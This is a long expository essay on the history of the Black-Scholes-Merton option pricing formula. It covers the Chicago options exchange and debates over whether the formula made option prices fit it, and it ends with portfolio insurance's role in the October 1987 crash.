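Black had a physics degree and a Harvard doctorate, and learned finance from Jack Treynor, a colleague at a consulting firm and one of the inventors of the capital asset pricing model. The model is a theory of how much return investors demand for risk. According to it, investors earn no reward for risks peculiar to one company, because they can get rid of those risks by owning many different shares. They are rewarded only for the risk that an investment will fall along with the whole market. Black applied the model to warrants and reached the differential equation, but spent many days trying to solve it without success.

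He met Scholes in 1968, and the next year they worked out how to combine shares and warrants so that the combination didn't tend to rise or fall with the market. Some risk remained unless they adjusted it continuously, as the $15 share shows, but they argued that investors could diversify this risk away, so the combination should earn only the riskless rate. They solved the equation by tinkering. Like Thorp, they replaced the share's expected growth in Sprenkle's formula with the riskless rate. They then used the same rate to convert the payoff into today's money, and checked that the result satisfied the equation.

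Robert C. Merton, a young economist at MIT, was the son of Robert K. Merton, the sociologist who named the self-fulfilling prophecy. He thought the result was a breakthrough but disliked the argument for it. He considered the capital asset pricing model unrealistic, and asked why an equation that supposedly depended on it contained nothing about investors' attitude to risk. He showed that if trading were truly continuous, there would be no risk left to diversify away. If the position earned anything but the riskless rate, traders would have what he called a "money machine".

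Black and Scholes were slow to accept this argument, but they made it the main one in their published paper and credited Robert C. Merton in a footnote. They included their older argument as an alternative, and Black continued to prefer it. He pointed out that even tiny trading costs make continuous adjustment impossible, so the copy can't be perfect. The older argument works with an imperfect hedge, but it relies on a theory of risk that Robert C. Merton thought was wrong. Scholes and Robert C. Merton received the Nobel prize in economics in 1997, two years after Black's death.

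Thorp had a more practical reason not to take the final step. Both arguments depend on a properly hedged position earning only the riskless rate, and he and Kassouf had been earning far more than that for years. In equilibrium, traders would already have competed such profits away, but they hadn't done so in the market where Thorp made his living.

### What the formula assumes

Black and Scholes listed the "ideal conditions" they assumed. Some were simplifications that later theorists could relax, such as a constant interest rate, a share that pays no dividends and an option that holders can exercise only on its last day. Others concerned how prices move and how people trade, and these were far from true in 1973. The last assumption in the table is not on their list, but the argument depends on it because the copier must be able to trade at the current price.

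| Assumption | Conditions in 1973 |
|---|---|
| The share price follows a log-normal random walk with constant volatility | Volatility varied, and prices could jump on sudden news |
| Trading costs nothing | Commissions were high, and the New York Stock Exchange still set minimum rates |
| Short selling carries no penalty | Whoever lent the shares kept the sale proceeds as security and often all the interest on them |
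| Traders can borrow the whole price of a share at the riskless rate | A Federal Reserve rule stopped investors from buying shares entirely on credit, and loans cost more than the riskless rate |
| Trades do not move prices | Large orders did |

Black, Scholes and Merton did not think the model described real markets exactly. Black's later article "The Holes in Black-Scholes" discussed ways to profit from the model's unrealistic assumptions.

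### From gambling to an organised exchange

People had traded options for centuries, but many regarded it as gambling. An option costs much less than the share, so a speculator who guesses correctly can make a large profit from a small stake. Britain banned options in 1734 and again in 1834, and France did so in 1806, though traders widely ignored these laws. Several American states followed, beginning with Illinois in 1874. After the crash of 1929 the United States nearly banned options nationwide, and the only options market left in the country was a small one run by brokers in New York.

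The new exchange began with a slump in grain trading. The Chicago Board of Trade dealt in futures, contracts to buy and sell at a set price on a set date. By the late 1960s government price supports had made crop prices so steady that few people needed such contracts. The exchange looked for something else to trade, and considered futures on the Dow Jones share index. According to the sociologist Yuval Millo's *Creation of a Market Network* (2004), the exchange's lawyer, Milton Cohen, warned that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, was unlikely to approve them. Wall Street brokers also said that they could sell options to the public more easily than futures, because an option buyer's possible loss was limited.

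The SEC's staff objected strongly. Most were lawyers who knew nothing about options, and they feared that standardised contracts would bring small investors into a market full of professionals. One senior official said approval would come "over his dead body". The discussions went on for more than two years.

Economists helped make the case for the exchange. William Baumol, Burton Malkiel and Richard Quandt of Princeton contributed to a report, commissioned by the Board of Trade, which argued that an options market could serve the public interest. In *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003), MacKenzie and Millo argue that economics was crucial in restoring the legitimacy that derivatives (contracts, such as options, whose value depends on another asset) had lost earlier in the century.

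Millo's own account of the SEC's decision gives more weight to politics. William Casey, who became chairman in 1971, had close ties to Wall Street firms, which were short of business and saw options as a new source of income. He also respected Cohen, who had led the SEC's study of the securities markets in the 1960s. Cohen met him privately late that summer. By Cohen's account, Casey was convinced and asked what order to give his staff. The SEC consented in October 1971, on condition that the exchange began as a pilot programme.

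The formula can have had little to do with that decision, since it didn't appear in print until 1973. Two journals had rejected the paper, one of them because its editor thought option pricing too specialised. The formula does seem to have helped the exchange afterwards. Burton Rissman, the exchange's lawyer, told MacKenzie that Black-Scholes let people see options trading as "efficient pricing" rather than speculation. "I never heard the word 'gambling' again in relation to options," he said. This is one participant's recollection more than 25 years later, and the exchange's success would have improved the reputation of options anyway.

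The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened on 26 April 1973. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*, it was at first allowed to offer only sixteen call contracts, but by that summer its volume was six times that of the old brokers' market. Standard terms made the contracts easy to resell. Competing market makers, who traded with their own money, quoted prices to buyers and sellers and needed a quick way to judge whether a price was too high or too low.

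### Black's price sheets

Calculating an option's price from the formula by hand takes several steps and a table of the bell curve, which is too slow for a trader who must answer a shouted offer. Black therefore ran the calculations in advance on a computer and sold traders printed sheets of the results.

Each sheet covered one company. MacKenzie reproduces one from 1976, which lists possible share prices down the left-hand side, with the strike prices next to them. The main part gives the value of each call on a series of dates. Beside each value is a smaller number, the delta, which is how many cents the call's value changes when the share price changes by a dollar. Black printed the interest rates, the dividends and his estimate of the share's volatility at the top. A trader who knew the current share price could find the right row and compare the printed value with the market price.

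Suppose a share stands at $100, interest is 5%, and Black estimates its volatility at 20%. His sheet would give these values for two calls with three months to run:

| Strike price | Value on the sheet | Delta | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $4.62 | 57 | $4.60 |
| $110 | $1.19 | 22 | $2.00 |

The first call is priced about right, but the second looks expensive. A trader could sell five of the second and buy two of the first as a hedge. If the share rose by a dollar, the trader would lose about $1.10 on the calls sold and gain about $1.14 on the calls bought. Small movements in the share price would therefore hardly affect the trader's overall position, and the trader would profit if the $110 call fell towards its value on the sheet.

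Black's estimate of volatility might be wrong. A price of $2.00 for the $110 call would be about right if the share's volatility were 25%. But at that volatility the $100 call should cost $5.60, and it is selling for $4.60. The two prices imply different volatilities for the same share over the same three months, so by the formula they can't both be right. Traders who doubted Black's estimates could therefore still use his sheets to compare one option with another.

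Traders soon had other ways to get the same numbers. Texas Instruments sold a pocket calculator that could work out the formula's values, and in 1975 the exchange adopted Black-Scholes for its computerised price reporting. According to the SEC Historical Society, veterans who had relied on intuition and experience gave way to younger traders with mathematical models. These traders could still disagree about how much a share would fluctuate, and so about what a given option was worth, but the formula gave them a common rule for how the prices of different options on the same share should relate to one another.

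## Did the formula make option prices fit it?

When the Chicago exchange opened in 1973, option prices there fitted the Black-Scholes-Merton formula badly. By the late 1970s they fitted it well. The simplest explanation is that the formula was right and traders slowly learned to price options properly. In *Constructing a market, performing theory*, MacKenzie and Millo argued instead that prices came to match the formula because traders used it to decide what to buy and sell, and because the market changed in ways that made the formula's assumptions more accurate.

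In the notation used earlier, p is the pattern of prices that the formula gives, and y₀ is the pattern that would have emerged in Chicago if nobody had known the formula. The claim is that actual prices, R(p), ended up closer to p than y₀ is. Nobody can observe y₀, and much of the disagreement comes from different guesses about it.

### Four kinds of performativity

MacKenzie took the idea of performativity from the French sociologist Michel Callon, who wrote in 1998 that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy". Callon borrowed Austin's term for utterances such as the court's declaration that a man is an outlaw. By "economics" Callon meant any activity that helps people understand or equip markets, including a broker's use of a rule of thumb as well as a professor's work.

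To say more exactly what a theory can do to a market, MacKenzie distinguished four types of performativity.

| Type | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generic performativity | People in the market, or its regulators, use the theory | A trader carries Black's price sheets |
| Effective performativity | Using the theory changes what happens | Sellers who trust the formula offer options more cheaply |
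| Barnesian performativity | The change makes the market more like the theory | Trading from the sheets moves prices towards those on the sheets |
| Counterperformativity | The change makes the market less like the theory | Trading on a theory that assumes smooth prices makes prices jump |

Generic performativity is fairly easy to establish because it only requires evidence of use. Effective performativity is harder to establish because people may use a theory without it affecting the outcome. MacKenzie cites Philip Mirowski and Edward Nik-Khah, who suggested that this happened in the American auctions of radio frequencies. The results might have been much the same without game theory, although economists celebrated the auctions as a triumph for it.

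Barnesian performativity is named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, who studied beliefs that confirm themselves. For example, a piece of paper is money as long as people treat it as money. Index funds are a modest example from finance. The capital asset pricing model implies that all investors hold the same mix of risky assets, which was plainly untrue. Financial economists then helped encourage funds that hold the shares in a market index, because they doubted that anyone could pick winning shares. As these funds became popular, more investors held the same mix, and the model's prediction became less wrong.

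MacKenzie accepted that readers could take "Barnesian performativity" as another name for a self-fulfilling prophecy. He preferred a new term partly to show that the effect is one case of a wider phenomenon, the use of economics as part of the equipment of markets. He also thought "prophecy" suggested mere beliefs, whereas a model built into software or an office routine can affect prices even if the people using it doubt it or have never heard of it. Merton's phrase also implies that the original belief was false or arbitrary, which MacKenzie did not want to say about the formula.

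The graded definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy allows for the last two points, since it requires neither a false belief nor a believer. It so covers Barnesian performativity whenever the theory makes a definite prediction about prices. But arbitrariness is a question of substance as well as terminology, because it concerns whether traders could have made any formula come true.

### Why a badly wrong formula would have failed

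MacKenzie asks what would have happened if Black and Scholes had made a mistake in their algebra, so that their formula gave double or half the correct value, and everyone had used it without noticing.

In an earlier example, a one-year call on a share at 100 was worth 10.45. With the doubled formula, it would sell for 20.90. A trader could sell the call at that price, spend 10.45 on the replicating portfolio and keep the difference, while buyers would lose money year after year. Some errors would be obvious without any theory. If the share were at 200 and the strike price still 100, the doubled formula would value the call at about 210, more than the share itself. The halved formula would value it at about 52, and anyone who paid that could exercise the call immediately and gain 100.

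This argument is convincing for large errors but less so for small ones. In the 1970s, copying an option meant paying commissions and interest, and the copy was never perfect. Traders could not profit from a discrepancy smaller than those costs, so several patterns of prices might have lasted. A shared formula could have influenced which pattern the market settled on, but it could not have kept prices badly wrong.

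That claim is more interesting than either of two extremes that the sociologist Kieran Healy describes in *MacKenzie's Engine* (2006). The first is that people "perform" every market, because a market consists of what people do. Unlike Halley's comet, the Chicago exchange would stop if everyone went home. Healy thinks this is necessarily true and not very interesting. The second is that any formula would have worked if people with enough authority had proposed it.

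Management scholars have had a similar argument about economics in general. In 2005 Fabrizio Ferraro, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton argued that economic theories can become self-fulfilling, whether or not the evidence supports them, by shaping how organisations work and what people expect of one another. A firm that assumes its employees are selfish may pay them in a way that rewards selfishness. Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss objected in 2009 that reality limits how far a false theory can make itself true, and Ferraro and his colleagues replied. The objection is stronger for options than for firms, because someone who spots an overpriced option can make money by correcting the price, whereas an employee who notices that the firm has misjudged its staff usually has no such opportunity.

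### From a poor fit to a good one

MacKenzie and Millo begin with evidence that prices did not fit the formula at first. Black and Scholes tested it against the diaries of a New York broker who recorded every option contract he arranged for customers. The fit was only approximate. Sellers generally got better prices than the formula implied, and the size of the error depended on how much the share's returns varied. Scholes's student Dan Galai then found that prices in the early days of the Chicago exchange were even further from the formula than the New York prices had been. Moving options onto an organised exchange evidently did not bring their prices into line at once, though any new market may need time to settle.

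Traders then used the formula to find discrepancies and trade on them. In the example from Black's sheets, the price of the $110 call implied a volatility of 25%, and the price of the $100 call about 20%. Economists call these figures implied volatilities. Traders who sold the first call and bought the second, a strategy called spreading, would push the first price down and the second up. If the $110 call fell from $2.00 to $1.34 and the $100 call rose from $4.60 to $4.81, both would imply a volatility of 21%, leaving no discrepancy to exploit.

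The formula's most important statistical test checked whether all options on the same share with the same expiry date had the same implied volatility, as they should if the formula is correct. Traders who used spreading were therefore removing the discrepancies that would have made the formula fail the test. MacKenzie presents this as a plausible conjecture. His evidence that traders worked this way comes largely from interviews, which he checked against one another and against published records where he could. The interviews show that traders used the formula for spreading, but they cannot show how much of the change in prices resulted from it.

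The third step concerns the formula's assumptions about costs and rules, which were wildly unrealistic in 1973. Trading became cheaper, partly because of computers and partly because American regulators ended fixed commissions on share trading in May 1975. Neither change required the formula, although economists who favoured free markets had campaigned for reforms of this kind. The formula contributed most clearly to an exemption from the Federal Reserve's limit on buying shares with borrowed money. MacKenzie reports that market makers won this exemption for shares they held as a hedge, provided the number was close to the delta that the formula recommended. They could then borrow the full cost of the hedge, so people had used the formula to make one of its own assumptions true.

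The formula may also have lowered option prices in general. MacKenzie suggests that earlier booms in options trading ended because options cost too much for buyers to profit often enough, citing Joseph Kairys and Nicholas Valerio's study of the American market in the 1870s. Once sellers had a pricing formula and a way to hedge, they could safely charge less, which attracted buyers and helped the exchange grow.

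Finally, MacKenzie says that the fit improved, and that by the second half of the 1970s the discrepancies were too small to matter economically. Mark Rubinstein, a financial economist who had traded on an options exchange, ran the most thorough early tests. He obtained the Chicago exchange's electronic records for the 30 most active classes of options from 23 August 1976 to 31 August 1978. Earlier researchers had often relied on quotations or closing prices, which might not match any actual trade.

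Even these records did not give a single market price to compare with the formula. While Polaroid shares stood at $37.50, one contract for the same call traded at $3.25, eight at $3.375 and one at $3.50. These prices were an eighth of a dollar apart, nearly 4% of the option's price, so nobody could expect every trade to match the formula exactly. Rubinstein used weighted averages instead. He also discarded records from the first and last 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) of each trading day. Early trades often filled orders left over from the day before, and traders made some of the late ones to influence the deposits they had to keep with the exchange.

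MacKenzie considers this filtering sensible, but notes that it removed some of the busiest trading of the day and relied on a view of which prices were natural. Removing noisy prices tends to make any sound model look better, but it would not make implied volatilities equal if they differed systematically through the rest of the day. The good fit therefore seems to be a real feature of the market, at least for average prices during the middle hours.

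The fit became even closer for options on share indices, which exchanges introduced in the early 1980s. In 1987 the economist Stephen Ross called option pricing theory the most successful theory in economics at explaining the data. The stock market crashed that October, and since then options with low strike prices have had higher implied volatilities than the formula allows.

MacKenzie uses this reversal against the view that the formula is simply the correct way to price options and that traders took a few years to learn it. If that were true, they should have kept using its prices. The reversal does count against the formula having been right all along, but traders could still have been learning throughout. Perhaps they adopted the formula in the 1970s because it was the best method available, then corrected it when the crash showed that share prices could fall much further in a day than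 it assumed.

### Was the pattern there before 1973?

MacKenzie and Millo's argument would be weaker if traders had priced options in much the same way before anyone published the formula. In *Performativity and Financial Markets*, Sotiropoulos and Rutterford (2014) describe a sophisticated options market in late nineteenth-century London. Their main source is a pamphlet by Higgins on how experienced investors and brokers priced options. These traders measured risk with something close to the average size of a share's price movements. They also combined contracts to reproduce the payoff of another contract, and had rules of thumb for pricing more unusual options.

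Some of this copying needs no theory of how share prices move. Suppose someone owns a share and a put with a strike price of 100. If the share ends at 130, the holding is worth 130. If it ends at 70, the owner can use the put to sell it for 100. Someone who instead holds 100 in cash and a call with the same strike price would also end up with 130 or 100. Ignoring interest, the two combinations must cost the same today, so anyone who knows the price of the put can work out the price of the call.

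This method ties the price of a call to the price of a put with the same strike price. It does not relate the prices of calls with different strike prices, such as 100 and 110. Traders got that relation from Black's sheets, and Rubinstein tested it. The Chicago exchange did not even list puts when it opened. Higgins's pamphlet is good evidence that traders could hedge and price options sensibly without economists, but it describes methods, so it cannot show how closely prices fitted the later formula.

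In a 2006 study of the Johannesburg Stock Exchange, Lyndon Moore and Steve Juh compared Black-Scholes values with daily warrant prices from 1909 to 1922 and with a broker's call option quotations from 1908 to 1911. They concluded that investors had an intuitive grasp of what made these contracts valuable. That makes it harder to believe that option prices were arbitrary until 1973, but someone can know that an option on a volatile share is worth more without getting the relative prices of a dozen options right.

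Scott Mixon's 2009 comparison of nineteenth-century and modern option prices provides some evidence for each side. He found similar main patterns in both periods, including higher implied volatilities at low strike prices, and concluded that modern models had not fundamentally changed how traders price options. He also found that in modern markets the level of prices was much closer to the models' values, and that options became sharply cheaper relative to the actual volatility of shares as soon as the Chicago exchange opened.

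The speed of that fall suggests that the exchange itself made options cheaper, since the formula had hardly had time to spread. But the similarity between the two periods makes the years between 1976 and 1987 look unusual. If implied volatilities were unequal before traders had seen the formula and again after they lost faith in it, then traders' use of the formula is a good candidate for explaining why the volatilities were nearly equal in between.

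Sotiropoulos and Rutterford defend performativity by returning to Callon's broad definition of economics. They argue that practical knowledge shapes markets just as academic models do, so we shouldn't expect a single model to have all the influence. This broader theory explains how London could have had a sophisticated market without a formula, but it is almost impossible to refute, because people in every market use some kind of knowledge. MacKenzie and Millo's narrower claim about one formula is easier to refute and more useful.

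### Did traders need this formula?

In 2011, Espen Haug and Nassim Taleb, who both worked as options traders, denied that options traders used the Black-Scholes-Merton formula at all. They said traders relied instead on older rules of thumb and on the link between puts and calls described above. When traders did use something that looked like the formula, they changed the volatility from one option to the next, which contradicts the theory behind it. Haug and Taleb also argued that Black, Scholes and Merton had only found a new justification for a formula that others already knew.

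This objection challenges the second step of the argument, that traders used the formula to find mispriced options. Black's customers in Chicago paid for sheets of values from the formula and carried them onto the trading floor, which is evidence against the strong version of the objection. Changing the volatility for each option also describes trading after 1987 better than trading in the period Rubinstein studied, when implied volatilities were nearly equal. MacKenzie agrees that traders now seldom use the original model without adapting it. He thinks its method of valuing an option by copying it has lasted better, and he quotes Taleb's own earlier remark that nearly everything in modern finance since 1973 is "but a footnote on the BSM equation".

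Haug and Taleb have a better case about who deserves credit for the formula, since Thorp had almost the same one by 1967. But traders who used his version would have bought and sold much the same options, so who gets the credit makes little difference to whether prices came to fit the formula because people traded on it.

### Did the market ever really fit?

In *On Performativity*, Nicolas Brisset (2017) accepts that the model had some empirical success between 1973 and 1987 but denies that it ever became self-fulfilling. He takes the crash of 1987 as proof that the financial world had never fitted the theory behind the formula.

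Brisset and MacKenzie partly disagree about what has to fit the formula. The formula gives prices for options, but it also assumes that share prices move without sudden jumps and with constant volatility. Traders could make option prices match the formula by buying and selling options, but they could not stop bad news from reaching the stock market and making share prices jump. Similarly, if every insurer in a town sets its premiums from the same flood map, the premiums will closely match the map even if the river floods elsewhere.

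MacKenzie concedes most of this. He says the assumptions about trading costs and borrowing became more realistic, but the assumption about share prices did not. Brisset is therefore right that the theory did not make itself true in Merton's strict sense. It could still have been self-fulfilling about option prices for a time, in the graded sense. Rubinstein's test compared options with one another, so it could not show whether traders were all making the same mistake about the shares.

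### Using, asserting and causing

Philosophers have objected to the word "performativity." Uskali Mäki, in *Saving Austin from MacKenzie* (2013), argues that MacKenzie and Callon misuse Austin's term. Saying "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is, in the right circumstances, making a bet, whereas publishing a formula at most causes traders to do things that change the market price, and causes can fail to have their usual effects. MacKenzie and Bamford accept in a later article, *Counterperformativity*, that a model does things "in quite a different way" from an everyday utterance.

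The philosopher Jakob Ortmann, in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?* (2026), thinks Mäki reads Austin too narrowly. Austin first separated utterances that do something from those that merely describe, but abandoned the distinction because describing is also a way of doing something. "The door is open" may be a reminder or a warning, and it may cause someone to close the door. Austin's later theory included such effects on listeners, so using "performativity" for them is consistent with it. Ortmann also notes that Francesco Guala and Mickey Peled have questioned Mäki's distinction between causing something and constituting it, since making a bet also depends on causes, such as the other person hearing it.

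Ortmann still finds MacKenzie's categories confused. They depend on people using a theory, whereas Austin was concerned with people saying things, and an economist can assert a theory that nobody ever uses. The boundary between generic and effective performativity is also unclear. If traders are part of the market, the market changes at least slightly when they start using a new model, so it is hard to see how they could use it without any effect. MacKenzie could answer that he meant a significant difference in outcomes, but then he would need to say how large it must be.

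In place of MacKenzie's four types, Ortmann proposes three.

| Ortmann's type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Communicating a claim has some effect on the world | Astronomers reclassify Pluto and people talk about it differently, but Pluto stays the same |
| Reflexive | Communicating a claim changes the thing it is about, in a way that affects how accurate the claim is | An economist calls a bank unstable and depositors withdraw their money |
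| Constitutive | The utterance creates the thing it refers to | Someone says "I resign" |

Reflexive performativity includes both self-fulfilling and self-defeating prophecies. This classification avoids Mäki's objection because it treats the bank run and the resignation as different kinds of case. Under it, anyone who calls the option formula performative also has to say what the formula was about.

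The answer depends on how the formula is read. Ortmann points out that it can be read as advice about the price a rational trader should accept, given certain assumptions and an estimate of volatility. Read that way, it is a conditional statement that stays true no matter how many traders follow it, so their trades can't confirm it. The formula would then have been performative only in the generic sense. It can also be read as a description of how markets price options, and that description can become more or less accurate as people trade. Black and Scholes seem to have meant both, since they explained how to profit from mispriced options and tested the formula against real prices.

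The formula can be a self-fulfilling prophecy only under the second reading. Under the first, it is a conditional statement, and the exemption for market makers brought about one of its conditions. The statement then applied to more of the real market, though it was no truer than before.

### What a before-and-after comparison can show

Suppose, with invented figures, that implied volatilities for options on the same share differed by five percentage points on average in 1973 and by one point in 1978. The formula's effect is the difference between the actual gap in 1978 and the gap that would have existed that year without it. If competition and cheaper trading would have reduced the gap to three points anyway, the formula accounts for two of the four points of improvement. If they would have reduced it to one, the formula accounts for none, even if every trader on the floor was using it.

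The formula's effect on prices is hard to isolate because there was no comparable exchange where traders did without it. Comparing prices before and after the formula is also difficult, since the Chicago exchange opened in the same year that Black and Scholes published their paper. Over the next few years its market makers gained experience, commissions fell and computers improved, all of which could have brought prices closer to the formula. MacKenzie acknowledges that a better fit is consistent with Barnesian performativity but does not prove it, and that judging the cause involves some conjecture.

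A sharper test would compare options within the same market. Each of Black's sheets covered a single company, so one could check whether implied volatilities became equal sooner for the companies whose sheets he sold. But if he chose companies whose options were already heavily traded, their prices might have converged faster anyway. The evidence would be stronger if the differences in implied volatility narrowed soon after each new sheet appeared.

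Without such a comparison, the best evidence is the way prices changed. Competition among sellers can explain why options became cheaper, but not so easily why calls with strike prices of 100 and 110 came to imply the same volatility. The fall in prices that Mixon found when the exchange opened also came too early for the formula to have caused much of it. Traders had little reason to aim for equal volatilities unless they were using this formula or one very like it, and the equality disappeared when they stopped trusting the formula after the crash. The formula probably helped make its predictions about relative option prices come true for about a decade, though nobody knows how much of the improvement in fit it caused.

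## Portfolio insurance and the crash of October 1987

Option prices in Chicago fitted the Black-Scholes-Merton formula until October 1987, when American share prices had their largest one-day fall on record. MacKenzie and Bamford argue that use of the formula may have made the fall worse, through a service called portfolio insurance. If they are right, traders who relied on the formula first brought option prices closer to it, then helped make share prices move abruptly, which the formula assumes never happens.

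A put option insures a shareholder against a large fall in share prices, but buying one greatly reduces the investor's returns. In 1976 the economist Hayne Leland realised that investors could get much the same protection without buying an option, by holding a replicating portfolio that copies a put and continually adjusting it. Leland helped set up a firm that sold this service. As share prices rose in the 1980s, large institutions such as pension funds used it to protect their gains.

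### Making a put by trading

Suppose a share costs 100, interest is 5% and volatility is 20%, and an investor wants to have at least 100 in a year's time. A share and a one-year put with a strike price of 100 would guarantee this. The put costs 5.57 by the Black-Scholes formula, so the pair costs 105.57. To copy the pair, the investor buys 0.64 of a share for 63.68 and lends the remaining 41.89 at 5%.

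If the share price falls 10%, to 90, the formula gives a holding of 0.43 of a share, so the investor has to sell about a third of the shares. After a rise, the investor would have to buy more. This works if the price falls gradually enough for the investor to sell along the way, but not if it drops before the investor can trade.

| Share price after a sudden fall | Shares to hold from then on | What the investor's portfolio is worth | What a share and a real put are worth |
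|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (no fall) | 0.64 | 105.57 | 105.57 |
| 90 | 0.43 | 99.21 | 100.21 |
| 80 | 0.22 | 92.84 | 96.98 |

After a sudden fall to 90, the investor is 1.00 worse off than someone with a real put, but can still reach 100 by the end of the year. A sudden fall to 80 removes the guarantee, because even if the investor sells every share and lends all the money, 92.84 will grow to only about 97.5.

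The formula also assumes that trades do not move prices. That is reasonable for one investor selling a third of a holding, but insured investors all sell at the same signal. Suppose bad news alone would lower share prices by 5%, and each fall of 1% makes insured investors sell enough to lower prices by a further 0.6%. The first 5% then leads to another 3%, which leads to another 1.8%, and so on, for a total fall of 12.5%. If each 1% led to a further 1% or more, the fall would continue until other investors stepped in to buy. Each investor's protection depends on selling before the others' selling lowers prices.

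### The week of the crash

The most detailed account of the crash comes from the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), a commission led by Nicholas Brady that had access to records of individual trades. It traced the first falls to two pieces of news on Wednesday 14 October. The American trade deficit was about $1.5 billion larger than traders had expected, and members of Congress were proposing to end tax benefits that helped finance company takeovers.

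By Friday evening the market had fallen about 10%. Portfolio insurance covered between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares, more than four times as much as at the start of the year. A typical programme called for selling over 20% of a portfolio after a fall of that size, so insurers should already have sold at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders knew how these programmes worked and could see that the insurers were behind. Some sold first, hoping to buy back more cheaply once the insurers caught up.

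On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%, the broader S&P 500 index fell about 20%, and S&P 500 futures fell 29%. Portfolio insurers preferred to trade these futures because it was quicker and cheaper than selling hundreds of different shares. They sold $4 billion of futures that day, over 40% of the volume excluding market makers' own trades. Three insurers also sold just under $2 billion of shares, out of just under $21 billion sold on the New York Stock Exchange.

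Selling in Chicago reached New York through arbitrage. When futures became cheaper than the shares they represented, arbitrageurs bought futures and sold shares, which brought the two prices back together. After about two o'clock, delays in the exchange's computerised order system made this too risky, and many arbitrageurs stopped. Futures then fell far below shares, and the gap frightened off potential share buyers.

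Even these sales were a small fraction of the amount required under the insurers' models. A trader at Leland's firm told his bosses that if he tried to sell the full amount, prices would "go to zero". Jens Jackwerth and Mark Rubinstein later calculated that if prices had followed the log-normal random walk that the formula assumes, the probability of the fall in futures would have been 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

That night the crash nearly set off something like a bank run. MacKenzie describes how banks refused to lend to trading firms because they feared the firms would fail. This refusal could have forced the firms to sell more shares and then fail. Buyers of S&P futures owed sellers about twenty times the amount that normally changed hands at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange after a day's trading. On Tuesday morning the exchange was still $400 million short. Three minutes before trading was due to start,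 the chairman of its bank agreed to cover the gap.

### How much of the fall did insurance cause?

The task force said that portfolio insurance played a leading part in the crash, and the Securities and Exchange Commission said that trading strategies using futures were a significant factor in making it faster and deeper. GAO's *Financial Markets* (1988), a study by Congress's audit office, attributed the crash to a mixture of economic, political, psychological and trading causes. MacKenzie and Bamford say that the crash was counterperformative to the extent that insurers' selling made it worse, and that this extent is hard to establish.

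Leland and Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, thought it played a small part in the crash. They pointed out that portfolio insurers' sales on 19 October came to only 0.2% of the value of all American shares. They doubted that such small sales could lower prices by a fifth, because buyers would have to be almost completely indifferent to bargains.

Kyle and Obizhaeva (2016), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, compared the insurers' sales with normal trading instead of with all shares, because most shares are not traded on any given day. The sales were about two thirds of an average day's volume. Using more than 400,000 trades in individual shares, they estimated how far large orders move prices, then scaled the result up to the whole market. They think this scaling matters because selling a given percentage of a day's volume has a much larger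 effect in a very active market. They predicted a fall of about 17%, and put the actual fall at 32%. The usual assumption, that selling 1% of all shares lowers prices by less than 1%, would have predicted a fall of 0.6%.

Kyle had worked for the Brady task force, so he wasn't new to the argument. His and Obizhaeva's method is also imprecise. It predicts a fall of 46% for the crash of 1929, when prices fell 25%, and 0.6% for the "flash crash" of May 2010, when they briefly fell 5%. But it weakens Leland and Rubinstein's argument, because it shows how sales that look tiny beside the whole market could plausibly cause a large part of the 1987 fall.

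A brief trading halt on Tuesday provides some more direct evidence. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading S&P futures at 12.15, which shut most insurers out of the market. The Dow soon began to rise, gaining 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed just after one o'clock, the insurers started selling again and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. But the halt also removed the alarming futures price from traders' screens, so relief may have contributed as much to the rally as the pause in insurers' selling did.

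Share prices also fell in countries where few investors used portfolio insurance. London was already down 10% by midday on Monday, before New York had opened. This is weaker evidence that something else caused the crash than it looks, because a storm had closed the London market on Friday, when the Dow had its largest points fall up to then. London was therefore catching up with New York as well as reacting to the news. Some American fund managers were also selling American shares in London that morning, to get ahead of the rush to sell at home. In Tokyo, prices fell only 2.5% on Monday but nearly 15% on Tuesday, after the crash in New York. Shiller, Kon-Ya and Tsutsui (1988), in *Investor Behavior in the October 1987 Stock Market Crash*, surveyed Japanese institutions and found that they had been thinking mainly about the fall in American prices.

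The falls abroad therefore do not rule out an American cause, but they show that a market can crash simply because its investors see prices falling elsewhere, even if they are not using a formula to decide when to sell.

Robert Shiller thought much the same had happened in the United States. In *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions* (1988), he treated the important question as what insured investors would have done if nobody had invented portfolio insurance. People have always sold falling shares to limit their losses, and Leland himself had written that old rules of thumb such as "cut your losses" came close to the ideal strategy. In Shiller's survey just after the crash, 5.5% of institutional investors said they used portfolio insurance, while 10.2% had some policy of selling to stop losses. Many investors were already nervous before the crash. About a third of individual investors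 and half of institutions said they had thought or talked about the crash of 1929 in the few days before the 1987 crash.

A count of investors is a poor measure of the money involved, since three portfolio insurers made most of the insurers' futures sales on 19 October. The task force also found that pension funds that adopted insurance had typically bought more shares as the market rose before the crash, because they expected to get out quickly if prices fell. Without insurance, some of these funds might still have sold in October, but they would have had fewer shares to sell.

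Shiller suggested that professional insurers could even make markets steadier, because their selling was more predictable than an amateur's and others could profit by buying from them. In October, though, some traders who predicted the insurers' selling sold ahead of them. Sanford Grossman had argued in 1987 that homemade puts hide useful information. If many investors buy real puts, the price of puts rises, and everybody can see that a fall in share prices would bring heavy selling. Investors who make their own puts send no such signal, so people who might have kept cash ready to buy do not know how much they will need.

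The danger was known before the crash. Kyle and Obizhaeva note that the SEC had published a study describing how portfolio insurers' sales might set off a cascade, and that on the day of the crash academics were holding a conference on a possible "market meltdown". These warnings were not self-defeating, perhaps because a fund that believed them had more reason to sell early than to hold on.

Portfolio insurance probably made the crash considerably worse. Kyle and Obizhaeva's estimate implies that it caused about half of the fall, but their method has been wrong by a factor of two or more in other crashes. The bad news and the investors who sold without a model would very likely have caused a sharp fall anyway.

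### The volatility skew

Since the crash, options with low strike prices have had higher implied volatilities than other options, a pattern called the volatility skew. MacKenzie and Bamford report that the nearly equal volatilities of the years before the crash have never returned.

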